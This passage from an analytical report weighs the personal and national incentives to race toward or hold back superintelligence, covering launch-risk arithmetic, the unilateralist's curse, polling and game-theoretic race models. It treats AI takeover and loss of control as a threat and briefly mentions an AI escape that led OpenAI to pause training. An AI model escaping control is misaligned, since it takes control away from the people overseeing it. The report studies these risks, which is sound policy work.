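Money also matters, because people with a poor quality of life have less to lose. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, and a launch would give each of them 60 excellent years. The highest risk of death worth taking is 40% for the one whose current life is 90% as good as those years would be, and 67% for the one whose life is half as good. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He argues that this applies to poor countries even though their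 populations are younger, because their youth only partly offsets their lower life expectancy and they still have fewer years left on average.

All this assumes that the poor would get the benefits. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads in AI might gain more than others, but his paper leaves this out. Unequal gains could easily reverse the ranking. Someone with 40 years left who has only a 50% chance of receiving the 20 extra years should accept a risk of 20% at most, compared with 33% for someone who is sure to receive them.

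The age and health of whoever decides could therefore matter a lot. Bostrom worries that if the people with influence over a launch are never very old or very sick, each new group may find its own reasons to delay, and a temporary pause could go on forever. But heads of government are often old. President Trump turned 80 in June 2026, so on life expectancy alone he has much less reason to wait than most of the people he governs.

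### What the builders stand to gain

Yampolskiy describes the builders as young and rich, which puts them among the people with the most reason to wait. If they hurry anyway, they must want something besides a long and comfortable life, disagree with him about the danger, or think their own restraint would achieve nothing. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as possible personal reasons for speeding up superintelligence.

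Profit can give employees of AI companies, many of whom own shares, a reason to keep working even when the gain isn't worth the danger. By Jones's figures, if an employee already consumes ten times as much as the average American, tripling that is worth a 12% risk of death with logarithmic utility, but only a 1% risk with a curvature of 2. However, the shares can pay off years before any catastrophe, and an employee who gives them up still faces nearly the same danger as long as everyone else keeps working.

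Fame and power depend on who builds superintelligence first. Some people would risk their lives to be remembered for building it, just as some people do to climb mountains. Yampolskiy's warning that nobody would stay in charge of a superintelligence gives power-seekers a reason to stop only if they believe him. A founder who thinks control is possible will instead see a reason to build it before a rival does, because whoever controls it will have enormous power.

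The hope of a longer life can be the strongest selfish reason to want superintelligence, as the previous section showed, but a cure for ageing would save a founder's life no matter which company discovered it. Someone who wants only to live for centuries should want the safest developer to build it reasonably soon, whether or not that developer is their own employer. So this hope can explain why a builder opposes a permanent ban, but not why they would race against a more careful company.

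Builders may also disagree with Yampolskiy about how large the risk is. Many of them worry that AI could severely damage or destroy humanity, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but they can worry about this without thinking it nearly certain. In the worked example, an average person should launch once the risk falls to about 10%. A builder who sincerely believes that the risk is already that low, and that success would bring centuries of healthy life, can understand the argument for restraint and still go ahead.

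It is hard to tell sincere disagreement from wishful thinking. Someone with shares, status and years of work invested in a project has a strong incentive to find its safety plan convincing, and may not notice the incentive's influence. The distinction matters little to the self-interest argument, because the builder acts on the lower estimate of the risk either way.

### The most optimistic developer decides

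Disagreement is dangerous when any one of several developers can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such a group will take harmful steps too often, even if its members are all altruists who make unbiased estimates. The most optimistic member goes ahead even when everyone else holds back.

The unilateralist's curse resembles a well-known problem in auctions, where the winning bidder has often paid too much because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

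In the model, each of *N* developers estimates the value of a launch and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The launch is actually harmful, but each estimate contains a random error. If each developer has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the launch to be good, the probability that at least one of them launches is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If the errors are normally distributed and the harm equals one standard deviation, *p* is 16%. The chance of a harmful launch is then 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

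Developers who know this can protect themselves by asking what they should believe if they turn out to be the most optimistic of the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the true value and the errors have the same spread, each of four developers should launch only when its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. In the example, that lowers the chance of a harmful launch from 50% to 9%. This caution would rarely prevent a good launch. If the launch were as good as it was bad in the example, at least one of the four would still go ahead 94% of the time. Even selfish developers have reason to be this cautious, since one who launches by mistake dies along with everyone else. But it requires humility about one's own judgment, and people who found companies to do what others think reckless may not have much of that.

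Real developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are not independent, although the model assumes they are. If ten developers all made exactly the same mistake, they would be no more dangerous than one. On the other hand, people who think superintelligence is far too dangerous to build mostly don't start companies to build it, so the developers' average estimate is probably already optimistic.

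*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without everyone's permission usually does more good than harm. That may be true of inventions in general, because society can keep the good ones and drop the bad ones. The argument is much less reassuring about a launch that nobody could undo, and Bostrom and colleagues say the curse is worse for irreversible acts.

The same arithmetic also works against restraint agreements. If a treaty takes effect only once every country ratifies it, the country with the lowest opinion of the treaty can block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. One pessimist about the treaty can therefore stop a worldwide moratorium that needs everyone's consent from starting, and one optimist about AI can make it pointless.

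One of their historical cases is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could produce a chain reaction and an extremely powerful explosion. He first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, in their telling, triggered the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Although his disclosure had helped start work on a bomb, his departure did not stop the Manhattan Project from finishing one.

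### What one resignation is worth

An AI engineer who is thinking of quitting is in a similar position. Suppose that resigning would slow a dangerous project just enough to lower everyone's risk of death by one in a million. That would save about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, making it one of the best things that most people could ever do. But the reduction in the engineer's own risk is worth only about $10, assuming a value of a statistical life of $10 million.

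A selfish engineer will stay on the project if the next best job pays $100,000 a year less. Resigning would have to reduce the engineer's risk of death by 1% to be worth even one year of that pay cut, which is 10,000 times the reduction it would bring. So even an engineer who is convinced that the project might kill everyone, and who badly wants to live, can have no selfish reason to leave.

A little altruism changes this. An engineer who would pay $100 to save a stranger's life should be willing to give up $800,000 to save 8,000 strangers. So someone who quits over the danger is much more likely to be acting out of concern for other people or for their own integrity than out of fear for their own life.

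The usual objection, that quitting achieves nothing because someone else would take the job, is partly right. If the replacement does the work 95% as well, the resignation has only a twentieth of the effect. It then saves 400 lives on average and is worth 50 cents to a purely self-interested engineer, who already had too little reason to leave. For an engineer who would pay $100 per life saved, leaving is still worth $40,000, which may or may not cover the pay cut.

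Employees with rare skills are harder to replace than those with common ones, and a company that fills a vacancy by hiring from a rival leaves the rival with a vacancy. An engineer who works on safety might increase the danger by leaving. The argument that somebody else would do the work also fails for a group. If a thousand engineers each stay for that reason, their combined work keeps the project going, and the company could not quickly replace them all if they left at once. This gives employees a reason to act together, as those who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* did in July 2026.

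The numbers are different for the head of a leading laboratory. If the head could lower everyone's risk of death by one percentage point by stopping, that would save 80 million lives on average. At $10 million per life, the reduction in the head's own risk would be worth $100,000 to the head. That is too low for someone with a fortune, because the $10 million figure describes ordinary people, and richer people will pay more to stay alive.

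Nobody knows how much more a billionaire would pay to avoid a risk of death. For someone who consumes 1,000 times as much as an average American, Jones's figures imply a value of a statistical life of about $20 billion with logarithmic utility. With a curvature of 2, the value is more than $10 trillion, which is more than anyone owns. These estimates extend the method well beyond anything economists have measured, but they suggest that very rich people should be especially unwilling to risk their lives for more money. Yampolskiy's argument therefore works best for the few people who are both very rich and able to stop a project, provided that a rival would not carry on without them.

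The price is also too low for large risks. With logarithmic utility, an average American would need about $100,000, spread over the rest of their life, to accept a 1% risk of death, as the price implies. For a 50% risk, the price implies $5 million, but the same person would need more than $600 million. With a curvature of 2, no amount would be enough. The price still works for the engineer, whose choice changes the risk by a tiny amount, but multiplying $10 million by 20% cannot settle a decision about a 20% chance of extinction.

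A government has a reason to act on much smaller risks than either of them. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth $10 to each American, and there are about 340 million Americans, so a government that counted only its own citizens' interests should spend up to $3.4 billion on a reduction worth $10 to the engineer. But each politician who runs the government gets only $10 of safety. Whether politicians act for their citizens depends on what voters want and how much that affects the politicians' careers.

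### What people say they want

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly in the US. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, in which 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly, and 27% thought the pace was about right, the latter according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

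A single poll can mislead, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five that used random samples. He left out polls of volunteers, which can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while a random sample put the figure at 3%. All five polls he compared found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In one of them, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally.

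People also worry about human survival. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. He reasonably takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk, but the question didn't measure how big they think it is, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something very unlikely. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

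Fewer people seem to want AI stopped altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it. The AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and found that a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules. A 2025 Gallup survey cited by Public Citizen (2026) is unusually useful because its question mentioned a drawback of rules. In that survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

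People are more hostile when asked about superintelligence itself. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about AI at the level of human experts and found a majority wanted developers never to build it, or to build it only after confirming it was safe and controllable. Just under one in ten fully supported it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its majority combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept the technology once it was safe. The second group has a lot in common with Bostrom's patient investor in safety research, but probably wants a much lower risk than he would accept.

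These answers don't show that the public has done the selfish calculation and chosen restraint. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. The most common fear, shared by 64%, was job losses. Many people therefore want AI for its health benefits but fear its economic effects. Gallup (2026) found that young adults, who have the longest careers ahead of them, have turned against AI most sharply, becoming more sceptical about both its overall impact and its effect on jobs. Bostrom's reasoning also implies that the young should be the most cautious, but their caution may come from thinking about work rather than life expectancy.

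Staff at the AI developer Anthropic expect AI to advance further by 2030 than the US public does. In August 2026, the company put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff (Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

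This gap could make the builders either more or less willing to hold back. Someone who expects Nobel-level discoveries within four years has more reason to hope for a cure for ageing in time, but also more reason to think that the danger is close. The survey measured expectations about progress, not about catastrophe, so it doesn't show which matters more to them. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, yet many of Anthropic's staff are building a technology that they think could soon do most of their jobs. This counts against the simplest account of self-interest, in which people avoid building what threatens their own jobs.

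The public's wish for a slower pace affects the laboratories mainly through politics, where each voter has even less influence than an engineer has over a project. Voters also have no obvious party to support. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

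## Whether to hold back when a rival may not

A government that shares its voters' wish for slower AI still has to decide what to do about a rival that may not slow down. In the simplest version, two states, usually the United States and China, each choose once between racing and holding back, without knowing the other's choice.

### The case for racing

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing. He expects superintelligence to give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which criticizes his position, quotes his warning that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake."

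Aschenbrenner does not deny the danger, but he objects to a treaty. He reasons that governments that come to fear superintelligence, as Yampolskiy hopes they will, will also have realised that being a few months behind could mean being behind for good. In a passage reproduced in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, he calls arms control "extremely unstable" in a tight race because a sudden dash for superintelligence is too easy. Each side would fear the other's dash even if it planned none.

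He also argues for speed on safety grounds. A country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to do extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment, while a country level with its rival would risk falling behind if it did the same. On this view, anyone who wants a careful builder to develop advanced AI first should want that builder to hurry now.

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made a shorter version of the case in October 2025, after the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, quotes the think tank's warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." As evidence, the think tank pointed to the chief executive of China's Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

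Hunter Ash, whom the LessWrong essay also quotes, argues that nuclear-style deterrence would not work for superintelligence. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and it can fire back if attacked. Ash sees building superintelligence and using it as the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%."

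### When racing pays whatever the rival does

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, reduces the argument to four quantities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army. In the paper's model, each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from managing risk. Three of the quantities are what the first country to get AGI receives (*A*), what the other country receives (*B*), and what both lose from the added danger if either accelerates (*c*).

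Countries that choose the same pace have an equal chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. This gives a country the following expected payoffs:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

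Suppose being first is worth 100 more than being second, and *x* is 20%. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 30, so the country should accelerate if *c* is below 30. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and an assurance game when it is less than *c*.

If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will bear *c* anyway. Joining the race raises the country's chance from 20% to 50%, which is again worth 30, and adds nothing to the danger. So a mutual race is an equilibrium in this model however large *c* is. This follows from the assumption that one racer creates all the danger. If a second racer increased the danger by more than 30, each country would do better to hold back once the other had started. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those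 that future work could change.

The model cannot show how often racing is the right choice, because it does not set values for any of the four quantities. The paper's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but its formula produces an assurance game just as easily. The model also assumes that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, which rules out a permanent ban. It assumes too that accelerating helps a country to be first, although the paper concedes that accelerating might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the country down. The escape that led OpenAI to pause its training in August 2026 was roughly this kind of accident, though it involved a company rather than a country.

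A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### Whether anyone would win

The case for racing assumes that there is a prize and that the winner gets to keep it. Grace (2026) doubts this in *AI as a Trojan horse race* and argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer.

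Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, develop the doubt by accepting Aschenbrenner's premises. They grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about their own survival. If so, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could race without a serious risk of war only in three cases:

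- China has not noticed what superintelligence would mean. But then the United States has no rival to race against.
- The project stays secret. This is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and nobody has a lead to spend on safety.

The third case is the most awkward for Aschenbrenner, since a lead long enough to allow careful work is also long enough to frighten the country behind. The possibility of Chinese spying doesn't help his argument either, because the lead shrinks if China can steal the American models, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

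Suppose the United States avoids war and builds superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman point out that its advantage can be decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up, which would also leave engineers the least time to work out how to control it. Even if the engineers succeeded, the few people in charge of the superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China, and ordinary citizens could lose any say in how the country is run.

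The threat of war is probably the weakest part of this argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Politicians might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, but they are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. However, a Chinese government that dismissed it would not be racing to build it.

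Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence. They cite research that traces the claim that it is almost entirely to people and companies connected with the United States, some of whom benefit from it. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China. However, a lack of public evidence is less reassuring when a government is secretive than when it is open, and Alibaba's roadmap shows that at least one large Chinese company aims to build superintelligence.

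Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how much a country would gain by winning the race. A country with very advanced AI could perhaps dominate one with today's AI, but it might gain no such power over a rival only one step behind. They doubt that anyone can get far enough ahead, because spies can steal models and catching up is often easier than leading. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could open a large gap, but it would also raise the chance that no human controlled the result.

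Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put their arguments against racing into a payoff table. At first, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers of racing, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because of doubts about the prize. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

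If the rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 for racing and 0 for restraint. With even the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back, it should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to break the tie by bringing extra benefits, such as shared safety research. They set aside a stronger tie-breaker, that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival.

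Their better argument is that no rival is certain to race, and that one country's race gives the other a reason to start. They therefore take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. If they are right that the rival's choice can change, restraint can be the better choice even in a true prisoner's dilemma. Take the first table in this report, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and suppose that China would race with a probability of 90% if the United States raced but only 30% if it held back. Racing is then worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 to the United States, and restraint is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. This result depends on China seeing the American choice before making its own, which the one-shot models rule out.

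A state might also hold back and threaten to sabotage any rival that doesn't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed this in 2025 under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each power would be ready to wreck the other's superintelligence project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles, which would make racing alone much less attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threat could only buy time, since better algorithms will eventually remove the need for large data centres that an enemy can find and hit. And if companies learn to keep hackers out, states could threaten only missile strikes.

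### How much worse than losing

Whether the danger outweighs the temptation depends on how leaders compare catastrophe with defeat. In the LessWrong essay's simple model, *W* is the value of winning, *D* is the harm of a catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the winner loses control. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. Racing against a rival that holds back is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*W* > *pD*, or equivalently *p* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

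If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, this limit is 50%, which is where Ash's figure comes from. The limit falls to 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the limit, the race is an assurance game. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of AI takeover at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement with China should be possible.

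Even where restraint is possible, a state may need to be confident that its rival will hold back too. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and the risk of one is exactly 10%, a state should hold back only if it is certain that its rival will. At a risk of 20%, it needs to be at least 44% sure. These figures assume that losing is as bad as winning is good. The author is right that making defeat worse never turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the confidence a state needs. If losing is 5 times as bad as winning is good, a state facing the 20% risk needs to be at least 71% sure. Ash is wrong about which game this is, but right that fear of a secret project makes holding back harder.

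Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of a rival outweighs the risk of losing control. A state close to building superintelligence thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. The state also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It sees a 10% risk of the worst outcome if it builds and a 20% risk if it waits, so it builds.

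The same state would wait if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. More generally, a state will wait only if it trusts its rival's restraint more than it trusts its own engineers. Katzke and Futerman argue that imperfect monitoring would be enough to keep both sides from racing, because a race is so dangerous. That is true for a state that expects a race to end badly, but a state with 90% confidence in its engineers would need monitoring that made it more than 90% sure its rival was holding back.

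### Four outcomes in one model

Roussel and colleagues put the danger, the prize and the two sides' abilities into a single model. A state that wins safely gets 1, and everything else is relative to that. The model has five variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead. It is 0 for equal rivals.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 it gets nothing.
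- The cost of catastrophe, *C*, falls on both states, which each get −*C*. It can be larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, governs how often the weaker side wins. When it is close to 0, the stronger side always does.
- The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

If both states make the same choice, the one ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*)). Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. With *σ* = 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5 times, which takes an equal rival's chance from 50% to 82%. A state's expected payoff is then

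P(win) × [*s*(own) − (1 − *s*(own)) × *C*] + P(lose) × [*s*(rival) × (1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*(rival)) × *C*].

For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1), this gives:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.500 | 0.182 − 0.123*C* |
| **State races** | 0.695 − 0.123*C* | 0.425 − 0.150*C* |

Pausing is the better choice once *C* is above about 1.6 if the rival also pauses, but only above about 8.9 if the rival races. Below 1.6, a mutual race is the only equilibrium, and Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, which they call Trust. Above 8.9, both states pause whatever they expect of each other, which they call Safe Harmony.

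*C* can be expressed as the highest risk of catastrophe a leader would accept for a chance at victory when the alternative is to lose safely. That risk is 39% at *C* = 1.6 and 10% at *C* = 8.9. So two leaders are bound to race if both would accept a 40% risk of catastrophe to avoid defeat, and bound to pause if both would refuse even 10%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, worry that officials will tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control rather than fall behind. Many such officials would be in the Trust range.

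Within that range, the trust a state needs falls sharply as *C* rises. By the figures in the table, when *C* is 2, a state should pause if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too. That threshold drops to 48% when *C* is 3 and 20% when *C* is 5. A small rise in the fear of catastrophe could therefore lead a state to pause, even if the rise is too small to make pausing the best choice whatever its rival does.

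A smaller prize also helps. For any two states, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *r* − 1,

and the best reply to a rival that races when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *r* − 1,

where *r* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two limits for equal rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that the winner could not dominate a rival close behind, *W* should be well below 1.

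The interests of rulers and the people they govern differ here. A ruler who expects a rival's victory to end in prison or death has little more to fear from a catastrophe than from defeat. For that ruler, *W* is 1 and *C* is close to 0, and racing is the only stable choice. A citizen who mainly wants a cure for ageing might be nearly as happy to get it from the rival. Suppose this citizen counts death as 0, so that *C* is also 0, but would keep more than about 61% of the benefits after a safe defeat. The citizen should then want to hold back if the rival does, by the formulas above. A citizen who would keep 90% should want to hold back even if the rival races.

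### When one side is ahead

The fourth outcome appears only when the rivals are unequal. The table applies the formulas with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Only a mutual race is stable | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | Trust decides | *C* above 8.9 |
| 73% | *C* below 2.8 | Trust decides | *C* above 4.3 |
| 88% | *C* below 1.4 | Leader pauses, laggard races | *C* above 3.6 |

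In the bottom row, the leader is so far ahead that it still has a 62% chance of winning if it pauses while the other side races. It gives up little by pausing, so it pauses once *C* passes 1.4. The laggard would almost certainly lose if both sides were careful, so it takes the risk of racing. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion.

These results give some support to Aschenbrenner's idea of a healthy lead, because the level of fear at which both sides pause drops from 8.9 to 3.6 as the lead grows. But a moderate lead widens the range in which only a race is stable, and a large one makes the country behind more reckless. The leader would also have to be willing to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. The model also doesn't show whether an American lead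 of 6 to 12 months is closer to the second row or the third, because Δ has no units of time.

### What the limits rest on

The "pause" in this model is closer to careful development than to a moratorium, because one side still builds superintelligence and wins, but with no risk of catastrophe. Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can build it safely, would reject that assumption, and even an optimist might expect some danger to remain. If a state that paused and won still had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and everything else stayed the same, the limits for equal rivals would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.7 and 13.8. A true ban would have the opposite effect, since no side would have to fear losing while it lasted. This is why Katzke and Futerman can find an assurance game among states that fear defeat as much as extinction, while Roussel and colleagues' formulas produce only a race for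 such states.

The 15% is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues chose it as a middle figure from surveys of AI researchers, in which median estimates of the chance of extinction are often around 5%, while 38% to 51% of researchers give at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. Those surveys covered the danger from AI in general, not how much danger racing adds compared with a pause. The next table shows how other figures would change the two limits for equal rivals. In the model a more dangerous race is also faster, because *B* depends on *s*, so the last column shows the limits with the speed advantage held fixed.

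| Risk if a racer wins | Limits in the model | Limits with a fixed speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21.3 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

More danger makes a mutual pause easier to sustain in both columns. Its effect on a state whose rival is racing depends on why the danger has risen. If the rival has found a faster but riskier method, holding back alone becomes much harder, and the upper limit rises to 21.3. If everyone learns that the existing method is more dangerous than they thought, the limit falls to 3.1.

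The upper limit deserves the most suspicion because it supports the striking claim that a state might hold back even against a racer. It exists only because a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning, which would prevent a catastrophe, so pausing cuts the total risk from 15% to 12.3%. In the RAND model and the LessWrong essay, one racer is as dangerous as two, and no fear of catastrophe short of certainty makes it rational to hold back alone. It seems doubtful that a country could take every precaution and still beat an equally capable but reckless rival almost one time in five. With *σ* at 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would win about one time in three, and the upper limit would fall to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas someone always builds it, so a higher *σ* only makes the slower side more likely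 to win.

In the model, governments play the game once, and each acts as one person. States that can watch each other and respond have other options, and a state can also reduce its safety work slightly without abandoning it.

### Whether leaders fear catastrophe more than they did

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived severity of a catastrophe is rising, which would move states towards restraint. They cite the open letter of March 2023, which drew over 30,000 signatures. They also cite a statement two months later in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with many researchers, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023 polls, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and 61% thought it posed risks to humanity. Governments followed with a US executive order, a declaration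 by 28 countries at Bletchley Park, and a network of AI safety institutes.

Almost all of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, so it shows that concern rose quickly then but provides little information about the two years before the paper appeared in May 2026. Public worry has probably kept growing, since Quinnipiac's figure for September 2026 was 73%, though its question was different from the one that produced the 43% figure.

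This evidence also fits the model poorly. *C* measures how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing, and human extinction is no worse now than it was in 2023. The letters and polls mostly show that people think catastrophe has become more likely. That would be a reason to raise the 15%, which the model holds fixed.

The fears of heads of government matter most for a treaty, and the American evidence since 2025 mostly suggests more fear of falling behind than of AI itself. Trump's response to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 included the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Rendall and colleagues. A forum post by Alexander Müller quotes a US Department of War memo as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." On the Chinese side, the LessWrong essay mentions a recent speech in which President Xi Jinping referred to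 the risk of losing control of AI, but its author admits that an outsider can hardly tell what to make of it. Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, where several of the model's authors work, concedes that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth its potential downsides.

Two of the seven people who wrote the paper have a stake in the answer because they hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Another tie is that Leonard Dung, one of the seven, also co-wrote the paper with Rendall and *Against racing to AGI*, so the three papers agree less independently than they appear to. These ties don't affect the algebra, which anyone can check, but they are a reason to be careful with these authors' reading of the political trend.

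The outcome also depends on which state's fear is rising. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C* and leave differences for later work. Suppose that *C* is 10 for the United States and 1 for China, and that the two are otherwise equal rivals. The United States then pauses no matter what China does, and China's best response is to race. China wins 82% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is still above 12%.

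## How rivalry trades safety for speed

Real developers usually face smaller choices than whether to race or pause entirely, such as whether to test a model for two months or six, and how many engineers to put on security instead of on the next product. Each choice can give up a little safety for a little speed, and a rival can respond by giving up a little more safety.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of this trade-off, and several later models extend it or argue with it. A number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has four parts:

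- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI.
- The safety level, *s*, runs from 0 to 1 and is the chance that a team's AI works without causing a disaster, if that team wins.
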